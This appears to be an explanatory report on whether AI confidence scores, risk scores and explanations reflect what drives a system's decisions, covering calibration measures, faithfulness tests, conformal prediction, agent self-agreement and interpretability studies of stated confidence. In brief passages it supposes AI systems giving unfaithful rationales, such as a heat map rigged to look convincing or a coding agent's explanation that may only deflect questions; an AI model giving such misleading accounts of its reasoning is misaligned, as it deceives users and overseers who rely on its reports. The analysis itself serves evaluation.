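# Do risk and confidence displays reflect what drives an AI system's decisions?

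## What risk and confidence displays show, and three questions to ask of them

Software that uses AI to support decisions usually shows something alongside the decision itself. A hospital system adds a number for how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A lender's system lists the factors behind a refusal, and a chatbot writes that it is "80% sure". A display is any score, label, ranking, heat map or rationale that a user sees beside an AI decision. It is meant to help the user judge whether to accept that decision. Whether it can do so depends partly on how it was produced. The number or reason shown often comes from a separate calculation from the one that produced the decision.

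### The main kinds of display

A risk score rates the chance of some event in the world, such as a missed loan payment or a new offence, with a number or grade. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, gives an everyday example in which a ward nurse gets the third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable on examination. Courts use risk scores too. Lumbroso (2026) recounts in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that judges in Virginia have been given one in felony sentencing.

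A confidence percentage is the chance that the system's own answer is right. People easily confuse it with a risk score. A system that reports a 3% risk of sepsis may be almost certain that the risk is low. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give "I am 80% sure" as an example of what a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write about its own answer. The model also assigns a hidden probability to each word it produces, and they point out that either the written figure or the hidden probabilities can be reliable when the other is not.

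Some products use a coloured label instead of a number. In 2024, a Google help page described a double-check button for the Gemini chatbot. The button marked a statement green when Google Search found similar content and orange when it found content that was likely different. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a toolkit for designers, treats the colours as a way of showing uncertainty.

The remaining kinds of display present reasons for a decision. A list of factors ranks the inputs. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might see "income, existing debts, time at current address". Datta, Sen and Zick proposed such reports for credit and other decisions in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, so that people could find errors in their files and learn what to change. A heat map colours the pixels or words that supposedly counted most within a single image or text.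 In an example from Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a model checks a claim against a passage of evidence, and the strongest colours could fall on "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Both displays use feature attribution, a family of methods that give each input a weight for its part in the decision.

Cited sources are links that a chatbot attaches to its answer. Gemini has a Sources button for them, but according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, some responses have no links. Finally, a written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences. Lumbroso gives the example of an AI coding agent that had to choose between two conflicting edits to the same file and wrote, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." The same words could give a true account of the choice or merely discourage questions about it.

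### Three questions

Anyone who wants to know what such a display is worth can ask three things about it:

1. Does it predict correctness? That is, do the figures or colours differ between right and wrong decisions in a way that matches how often the system is right?
2. Is it faithful? A faithful display reports what actually caused the system's decision.
3. Does it help the user? With the display in view, people should accept more of the right decisions or catch more of the wrong ones.

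Sun similarly divides the quality of explanations into faithfulness, plausibility and utility. Whether a number predicts correctness is a separate question, because it can predict errors well without explaining them.

A display can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a heat map that colours random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of map more convincing, so they accept correct outputs more often and do better at their task. The map predicts correctness and helps users, but it gives a false account of the model's reasons by design. Nobody would build this map, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that milder versions could easily arise, since any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the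 model is right will improve users' results. Better results among users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Gemini's colours could be a real example of the same pattern. Green statements may well be true more often than orange ones, and this can be measured. But the search ran after the answer was written, and Google cautioned on its 2024 page that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used" to write it.

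A display can also be faithful without being correct. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) want language models to express "faithful uncertainty", wording that matches the model's internal state. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. But a model can keep giving the same false answer. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge in the model will remove them.

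On the third question, extra detail can make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found this when it showed some of its 240 participants how an AI system had judged a used car's price from the photographs and from the specifications separately.

### Confidence: two calibrated displays

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Display A shows 80% beside every answer. Display B shows 95% beside 60 answers, 57 of them right, and 57.5% beside the other 40, 23 of them right.

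Confidence figures are calibrated when they match success rates: of the cases marked 80%, about 80% are right. Both displays meet that standard exactly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, taken over groups of cases. One sorts the cases into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group, and weights it by the group's share of all cases:

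ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

For display B this comes to 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.575 − 0.575| = 0. Display A has one group, with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence, so its result is also 0.

Display B is nevertheless much more useful for finding the 20 errors. Display A gives no hint where they are, so someone with time to check 40 answers has to pick them at random and will find 8 errors on average. With display B, the same person can check the 40 answers marked 57.5% and find 17 errors. The other three are among the answers marked 95%.

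Only Display B has discrimination, meaning that its scores separate right decisions from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Display B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs, and the bet wins in 969, loses in 69 and ties in 562. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.78. Every pair in Display A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

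Conversely, a display can rank answers as well as B does but show figures that are far too high. Suppose display C keeps B's two groups but labels them 99% and 90%. Its AUROC is the same as B's, but a user who takes 90% as good enough will accept every answer, including all 20 errors.

| Display | Confidence shown | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
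| B | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.126 |
| C | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 0.154 | 0.78 | 0.169 |

The last column gives the Brier score, which is sensitive to both faults. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer it to ECE on one point, because a developer can push ECE towards zero by quoting the model's overall accuracy every time, as display A illustrates.

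Display B is fairly typical. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for language models on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. If a developer withholds the 40 answers that B marks 57.5%, the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, but 23 of the 80 right answers are lost. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss became negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or more, which they had not seen any method reach on questions that depend on knowledge.

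Another reason to be somewhat suspicious of a low ECE is that it is an average over all cases, so overconfidence on one kind of question can cancel underconfidence on another. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model with an ECE of 0.045 over all its Portuguese test items and 0.312 on the items about dates and times. ECE tends to be higher in small groups, which explains part of the difference but hardly all of it. Often no calibration figure is available. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent language models and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

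### Reasons: a loan panel that credits the wrong factor

Suppose a bank's model approves or refuses loans on postcode alone, but the panel beside each decision names income as the main factor. A loan officer opens the file of an applicant who earns £24,000 and lives in a postcode that the model refuses. The panel makes sense to the officer because a low income is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan. Looking through a thousand old files would make the officer trust the panel even more, because people in the approved postcodes earn more on average, and so the files would show that applicants with low incomes are usually refused.

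To find out what drives the decision, someone has to change the file and run the model again.

| Change to the file, all else as before | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| Income raised from £24,000 to £60,000 | Refused |
| Debts cut from £9,000 to zero | Refused |
| Postcode swapped for one in an approved area | Approved |

This is an intervention test: the tester changes one suspected cause and watches whether the decision changes. Here it shows that the panel is unfaithful to the model's reasoning, even though it is plausible, meaning that it looks convincing to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping faithfulness and plausibility separate, and on keeping human opinion out of any test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so human approval measures plausibility. Jacovi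 and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it can have legal consequences.

Datta and colleagues turned the test into a measure. An input's influence is the difference in some quantity of interest, such as an approval rate, before and after the analyst randomises that input. In their example, a removal firm screens applicants with a model that approves 20% of the women. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated in the data, so correlation alone cannot show which of them the model uses. When the analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, the number of approvals stays the same. Randomising lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%, so lifting ability has the greater influence.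 For a single applicant, influence can be the probability that randomising an input flips the decision. In the loan example, if half of all applicants live in approved postcodes, a random postcode flips the refusal half the time, so postcode has an influence of 0.5 and income an influence of 0.

The equivalent test for heat maps is erasure. The tester deletes the words the map marks as most relevant and expects the output to change, or deletes the least relevant words and expects it to stay the same.

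Correlated inputs cause two of the test's weaknesses. Changing one input alone deliberately breaks its link with the others, but this can create files that rarely occur in real life, such as one that combines a very high income with the debts and address of someone poor. How a model treats such a file is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary ones. An input can also stand in for something else. If one ethnic group lives mostly in the refused postcodes, it will get fewer loans, but the test will give ethnicity an influence of zero because changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity doesn't affect the decision. To deal with this, Datta and colleagues measure each input's influence on the gap in approval rates between groups, which would reveal the postcode as the proxy.

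A test that changes one input at a time can miss the influence of redundant inputs. Suppose a model refuses an applicant if either the postcode or the code of the nearest bank branch points to a certain district. Changing only one code leaves the refusal in place because the other still points to the district, so each input seems irrelevant. The decision changes only when the tester changes both. Datta and colleagues therefore also define the influence of a set of inputs, and each input's share of the influence of the sets it belongs to. Because 20 inputs have more than a million possible sets, computing these measures exactly takes too much computation in practice, and testers have to estimate them from a sample.

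Tests of this kind face a more basic objection when the display is a written explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests which look only at a model's outputs show whether its answers and explanations are consistent with each other, not what happened inside the model. This objection is serious for a rationale that describes a chain of reasoning, but it has little force for the loan panel, because the panel's claim is about inputs, which the tester controls. Such tests are much better at catching an unfaithful display than at confirming a faithful one, because one counter-example shows that a method is not faithful everywhere, while a proof of faithfulness would have to cover nearly every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach and that researchers should ask how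 faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs.

Most users cannot rerun the model. Lumbroso suggests that a stated reason should at least include the condition that would have reversed the decision. For example, the coding agent might add that it kept the newer version because the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. That reason may also be made up, but someone else can test it by removing the old reference and running the agent again to see whether its choice changes.

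### Reliance: when a display helps

A display helps if it improves what people do with the system's decisions. The standard is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure such reliance, and they explain why simpler measures mislead. Self-reported trust is only an opinion of the system, and the rate of agreement doesn't show whether people agreed in the right cases. Lee and See had earlier distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, in *Trust in automation*. Their examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper-mill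 operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

A good confidence score can leave people worse off than no score if nobody is in a position to act on it. Mishra and colleagues use a scheme that sorts each decision by whether the person followed the advice and whether the advice was right. In the confidence example, a user who accepts all 100 answers follows 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones. If the user sees display B and reverses all 40 answers marked 57.5%, they correct 17 errors but spoil 23 right answers, and the number of correct decisions drops from 80 to 74. Display B is useful only to someone who can bring other evidence to those 40 cases. If that person settles 36 of them correctly, the number rises to 93.

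Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid too readily. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, distinguishes commission errors, in which people accept the aid's mistakes, from omission errors, in which they miss what it does not flag. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of both from aviation and monitoring tasks, and of automation bias in work with AI, including medical diagnosis. The EU's AI Act also uses the term, and requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of the tendency (European Commission, *Article 14*).

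*Deciding with the machine* gives hospital examples of both under-reliance and over-reliance. A nurse who has seen dozens of false alarms in recent weeks dismisses the night's third sepsis alert by reflex, which is under-reliance if the patient is ill. In the over-reliance example, a novice notices that a patient is getting slightly worse but puts off reporting it because the system has not flagged anything. A hospital that reviewed only the alerts its staff had accepted or dismissed would miss the second error, because there was no alert to review.

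## Scores computed from the model's outputs

Many confidence figures are computed from the raw scores that a model uses to decide. Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes, analyzes a chest X-ray. It scores pneumonia 4, heart failure 2 and a normal chest 1, and it picks pneumonia because that score is the highest. Software then converts these scores, in several steps, into the "84%" or green label that a doctor sees, and each step discards some information.

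### From raw scores to a coloured label

The first step turns the raw scores into probabilities. The usual method, the softmax function, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total:

probability of pneumonia = e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 ÷ 64.7 = 0.84

Heart failure gets 0.11 and a normal chest 0.04. The conversion uses only the differences between the scores, so −6, −8 and −9 would give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. It also makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the three classes share the full 100% even if the patient has a disease that isn't on the list.

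A display that shows only the top probability hides the alternatives. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 84%" can't tell whether heart failure is a serious possibility that might call for a different test.

The developer may then recalibrate the figure, adjusting it to fit the success rate on past cases. One simple method, histogram binning, groups past cases by confidence and replaces each figure with its group's success rate. If predictions with 80% to 90% confidence were right 71% of the time, every new case in that range shows 71%, and the differences within the range disappear.

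Many products compare the score with a threshold. Suppose a second reading costs £5 and a missed error costs £50. At a confidence of p, the second reading is worth paying for if (1 − p) × 50 is more than 5, so the threshold is 90%. If a missed error costs £5,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%. Someone who sees only "accept" or "review" doesn't know which costs the developer assumed. Coloured bands have the same problem, and they also hide some differences between scores and exaggerate others. If green starts at 80%, scores of 81% and 99% look the same, while 79% looks quite different.

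### Why the top probability can be badly calibrated

Softmax keeps the raw scores in order, so the top probability always belongs to the class the model picks. If heart failure's score rose above 4, the decision and the displayed figure would both change. The top probability is faithful by construction in the narrow sense that it comes from the same scores as the decision, but it doesn't explain why pneumonia scored 4. A loan model that refuses applicants by postcode could show "95% sure" beside a refusal, and although that figure would come from the scores behind the refusal, it wouldn't show that the postcode was the reason.

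The model's decision puts almost no limit on the size of the confidence figure. Multiplying or dividing all the raw scores by 10 changes none of the model's decisions, so its accuracy stays the same. But multiplying raises its confidence in pneumonia from 84% to practically 100%, and dividing lowers it to 39%. A model can therefore be very good at choosing the right class and very bad at estimating the chance that its choice is right.

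Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made this problem widely known. They found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much too confident. Training was a likely cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty that training minimises by making its probabilities more extreme. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature, before the softmax step. For the X-ray it works like this:

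| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 (unchanged) | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Heart failure | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Normal chest | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Colour, if green starts at 80% | Green | Green | Amber |

At a temperature of 2, the model halves its scores to 2, 1 and 0.5. The ranking and the decision stay the same, but the top probability drops from 0.84 to 0.63 and the label turns amber. A developer who changes the temperature therefore has to set the thresholds again. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that never changes a decision.

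The developer picks the temperature that makes the correct labels as probable as possible overall on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases the model has not trained on. The level of the displayed figure therefore depends on how the model did on the calibration cases, which had no part in the decision. For one image classifier with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 by adjusting only the temperature.

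Temperature scaling can correct confidence figures that are too high throughout, as in display C of the earlier example, but it can't make a poor score good at finding errors. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the cases by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can shift somewhat, but the method uses no new information about which answers are wrong.

The calibration set can also produce misleading scores. If the model gets every case in it right, the usual rule sets the temperature to zero, which raises the model's confidence to 100% in every case. This is a risk with small sets, since a model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors in 20 cases. As a simple safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding any temperature that raises the model's confidence. The labels can cause problems too. According to *Confidence Calibration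 under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), the standard methods all assume that each case has one correct label. If radiologists disagree about a scan and the calibration set records only one opinion, "80%" means an 80% chance of matching that opinion.

### Calibration now, and on unfamiliar cases

Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, got 86.2% of the images right with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so the more accurate model ended up slightly better calibrated. Underconfident models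 need a temperature below 1, which the safeguard against small calibration sets would rule out.

These results hold for photographs like those in the calibration set. Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on images degraded with fog, blur and other faults, at five levels of severity. At the two worst levels, temperature scaling worsened the calibration of EVA, a newer model, raising its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Degraded images usually lower a model's accuracy more than its confidence. An underconfident model can absorb some of this drop before it becomes overconfident, but recalibrating it on clean images probably removes that margin.

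Among medical images, recalibration helped about as much on skin photographs as on ordinary photographs, but less on breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. A hospital therefore needs its own labelled cases to check calibration, because a good figure from another kind of image, or even another scanner, may not apply to its patients.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Language models need a different approach because their hidden probabilities apply to single tokens (words or parts of words), not whole answers. Asked for the capital of France, a model could write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among these wordings, so the probability of any one of them is lower than the total probability the model gives to Paris as the answer.

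In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead ask a model the same question many times, use another language model to group the answers by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven out of ten answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, this figure was very well calibrated on four sets of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is because training tends to remove miscalibration that is easy to fix. If a model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its answers agree, training could lower the model's penalty by making those answers less probable.

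The result doesn't carry over to the models that most people use. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses and helps turn a base model into a chatbot. It also broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering. The proposed explanation for the original result requires a model to predict which answer it will reach, which is hard before it has worked through the problem.

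Computer code is a hard case for scores of this kind, because one wrong condition can make a fluent program fail. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a correct program compares every pair of items in a list and a faulty one compares only neighbours. The model was about equally confident in the tokens of both. The study tested 17 scores on four open code models, including token probabilities, disagreement between samples and ratings by a second language model. Even the best score for each model and set of tasks had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. Recalibration made the scores match success rates much better, but they then predicted little more than the overall pass rate, much like display A, which showed 80% beside every answer. The four models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the scores may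 work better on the largest models.

With an ensemble, the developer compares the outputs of several separately trained models rather than several runs of one model. The developer can average their probabilities, but the average hides any disagreement between them. Three models that give pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have the same average as three that all give 0.5. In the first case, a doctor might want to know why one model gave 0.9. If the decision is also based on the average, the confidence is faithful in the same narrow way as a single model's top probability. If the decision comes from one model and the others are only used to check it, their disagreement is evidence from outside the process that produced the decision.

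Neither kind of agreement guarantees that an answer is right. Models that learned from the same faulty data can make the same error, and so can repeated runs of one model, which differ only in the random choices made along the way. Agreement between runs estimates how repeatable an answer is, but only roughly when there are few runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) gives a formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence. The margin is 43 percentage points in either direction with ten runs and 78 points with three, which is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. The formula is very cautious, so the real error will often be smaller.

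### Can agreement detect failures by AI agents?

Mehta's main subject is AI agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as searching for documents and reading them, to complete a task. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using facts from more than one document. On a subset of 100 questions with five runs each, Mehta compared agreement with stated confidence for three of the models, asking each to rate its answer from 0 to 100 after every run. Agreement was clearly better at detecting failures, and adding stated confidence to it brought no improvement. Newer results are less favourable to agreement, however:

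| Comparison | Stated confidence (AUROC) | Agreement between runs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta: three models, questions across several documents | 0.48–0.55 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Ma and colleagues: three newer models, household, app and shopping tasks | 0.77 on average | 0.63–0.73 on average for six earlier measures, 0.81 for a new one |

The second row comes from *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran each task ten times. On average, stated confidence beat all six earlier measures of agreement. The two studies are hard to compare directly because their models, tasks and ways of asking for confidence differed. Ma and colleagues had the agent judge whether each run had succeeded and give a probability. They also represented Mehta's approach by the number of different action sequences, although Mehta had found disagreement over the final answer more useful for three of his four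 models. Counting sequences works badly on long tasks, because one harmless extra step makes a run count as different. On the app tasks, the sequence count had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53, about chance level.

The new measure compares what the agent does each time it is in the same situation. In one household task, the agent had to put a salt shaker on a cabinet, and it was run ten times. In five runs it began by looking around, and in the other five it went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 began the same way, so agreement at that point was 0.44. In all ten runs the agent later reached a second countertop and did the same things from there, so agreement there was 1. The score for the task combines these figures, giving more weight to situations reached in more runs. This seems a better way to measure agreement, but someone has to define when two situations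 count as the same.

It still misses errors that the agent repeats. The new measure reached only 0.64 to 0.72 on the shopping tasks, perhaps because failed runs also follow the usual routine of searching, clicking and buying. In Mehta's experiment, the agent behaved consistently but was marked wrong on 5.5% to 10% of tasks, although some of these answers were correct and the automatic marking rejected them for their wording. The share of agreeing runs is also not a reliable probability, since its ECE was between 0.09 and 0.17.

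Agreement between runs can still help decide which answers to withhold. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy for three of the four models rose from between 74% and 82% to 87% or 88%, and they still answered 54% to 62% of the questions. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%. Taking the majority answer of three runs, without withholding any, raised accuracy by at most two points. Each extra run costs as much as the first, and an agent that sends emails or spends money can't simply repeat the task to see whether it does the same thing.

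A confidence figure for each step doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to succeed and is right 95% of the time at each. If errors at different steps are independent, about 60% of runs will succeed. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% will succeed, and if no run contains more than one error, only 50% will. A confidence figure of 95% at each step would be calibrated in all three cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this point formally and find that errors in real runs are linked. In their tests, averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only at late steps, where a user may be relying on a long chain of earlier work.

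### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the correct answer. To build 90% sets, the developer measures how badly the model did on each of, say, 99 labelled X-rays kept for calibration. A simple measure is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. The developer then sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that value is 0.90, the set for a new X-ray includes every label with a probability of at least 0.10. For the patient in the example, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure", since their probabilities are 0.84 and 0.11. The set would have only one label in a clear case, but might include all three in a confusing one.

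If the new cases come from the same population as the calibration set, at least 90% of the sets will contain the correct label on average. This holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole rather than to each patient, so if a patient's set contains only one label, that doesn't mean the label has a 90% chance of being right.

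*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction sets can contain the correct label at the target rate overall but less often for some cases. A model that has memorised 90% of a population and learned nothing about the rest can meet a 90% target with sets that contain the correct label for everyone it has memorised and no one else. The paper reports a milder version of this with a tumour classifier trained on tissue images from one hospital. When 10% of the new images came from a second hospital, the standard sets still contained the correct label 90% of the time overall, but clearly less often for the images on which the classifier was unreliable.

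The calibration set in that experiment included images from both hospitals. If it had come only from the first, the overall guarantee would not have applied either. Developers generally can't offer a guarantee for every individual case without making the prediction sets uselessly large, so they have to rely on guarantees about groups. Users may therefore be least protected with unusual patients, even though those are the cases where they most need protection.

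### Scores made by a second model

A developer can also leave the first model unchanged and train a second one to predict when the first is wrong. Zhou and colleagues call theirs an audit model and train it on recent cases labelled by whether the first model got them right. Its inputs can include the case itself, the first model's probabilities and a measure of how far the case lies from the original training data. When they used the audit model's predictions to build conformal sets, coverage of the unreliable tumour images improved while the average set size stayed about the same.

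A score like this can predict errors well even if it is unrelated to what caused the decision. Suppose the second hospital stains its tissue samples a darker purple, and the tumour classifier makes more errors there. An audit model could learn to give low confidence to dark purple images, and a low figure would then be a good reason to have a pathologist look again. But the classifier may have based its decision on the shape of the cells. An intervention test could check this by changing the colour of an image. If the confidence changes but the decision and the classifier's own scores don't, the confidence depends on something that doesn't affect the decision. Turning off the audit model would remove the confidence figure from the screen without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

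The audit model's score can reflect more of what produced the decision if it draws on the first model's probabilities or internal state. Using the internal state may be promising for code. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that models' internal states differed between correct and faulty programs in ways that did not show up in the token probabilities, although they describe this result as exploratory. The score would still depend partly on what the audit model had learned about past errors.

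Second models also make errors of their own. Zhou and colleagues prove a guarantee for hard cases that weakens as the audit model puts more cases in the wrong group. With a target of 90%, suppose that truly hard cases make up 10% of the total and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases. The guaranteed coverage of the hard cases then falls to 68%:

0.90 − 1.1 × (0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.68

Actual coverage may well be higher, since this is a lower limit. But the audit model must be trained on recent labelled cases, and a hospital that has just changed its scanner may have very few.

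## Confidence that a language model states about itself

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, and repeated runs cost money, so "I'm 80% sure" is often the only figure a developer can show. The model generates this sentence like any other text, so the number could simply be what people usually write in such places. The agent experiments described earlier tested only whether the number predicts correctness, not whether it is faithful, which depends on what produces it inside the model.

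### Where the number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and its answer, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it has written it, store the result and report it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose internal calculations researchers can inspect and change.

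In their main experiment, the model reads a trivia question and its own short answer, then a line break, then instructions to choose a confidence rating. The text ends with a colon, after which the model writes the rating. For every token, the model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that it revises in about 60 layers. Each token's state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the state at the line break can't reflect the instructions. If the model's rating depends on an evaluation stored at the line break, the model made that evaluation before it read the instructions.

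The first test was steering. The researchers took the average state for high-confidence answers, subtracted the average for low-confidence answers, and added the difference to the model's state at one position while it was running. They did this separately for several positions:

| Position where they steered | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
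| Last token of the answer | Clear |
| Line break after the answer | Clear, strongest in layers 21–25 |
| Token after the line break | None |
| Colon just before the rating | Clear, strongest in layers 30–35 |

The effect appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the final colon, as one would expect if the model stores the evaluation at the line break and then moves it to the colon.

The researchers next used patching to test whether the stored state is enough to produce a rating. They replaced the answer tokens with averages from other questions so that the model could no longer assess its answer, and its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original state at the line break, in one layer only, brought back part of the confidence, but restoring the state of the next token had no effect.

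A swap experiment provides evidence against another explanation for these results, that the line break only stores the content of the answer and the model evaluates it later. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, without changing the words of the second question or its answer. Stated confidence dropped, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence also brought in content from another question, but they did not consistently raise or lower stated confidence.

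Finally, they traced the evaluation's route by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one token's state draws on another's. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question or the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. The evaluation therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

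This last experiment is the weakest of the four. It worked only with a very short prompt. The original prompt had more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, and with it, blocking the direct route had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the instructions instead. Even with the short prompt, about four in five ratings stayed the same. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe the stored evaluation as the dominant route and do not rule out others. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for the most part, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone made little difference because the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

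### What this means for faithfulness

The model selects the answer's first token at the colon before the answer. If stated confidence were a readout of the evidence behind that choice, steering there should have changed it. Token probabilities also suggest that it is not a readout, since six measures of them together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%.

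The stated confidence therefore reflects a real assessment inside the model, but the model makes that assessment separately from its choice of answer. When a model writes "I'm 80% sure the capital is Canberra", the 80% can accurately reflect how it rated "Canberra" after writing that answer. It does not measure how strongly the evidence favoured Canberra over Sydney when the model chose. Stated confidence differs in this respect from an image classifier's top probability.

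Gemma 3's stated confidence was a worse guide to its errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. This was the case even though a model that evaluates its answer afterwards might notice a mistake it missed while writing, as a person rereading can.

### Four phases of answering and abstaining

A model can have an internal assessment that doesn't influence what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for such an influence in one simple decision, whether to answer a question or abstain. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each and analysed four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

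1. The models answered every question, with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, recalibrated by temperature scaling, and separately asked each model to state its confidence.
2. The models saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option, and with advice to avoid errors.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 towards higher or lower confidence and counted how often it abstained.
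4. The models received an explicit rule: abstain if your confidence is below T%, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

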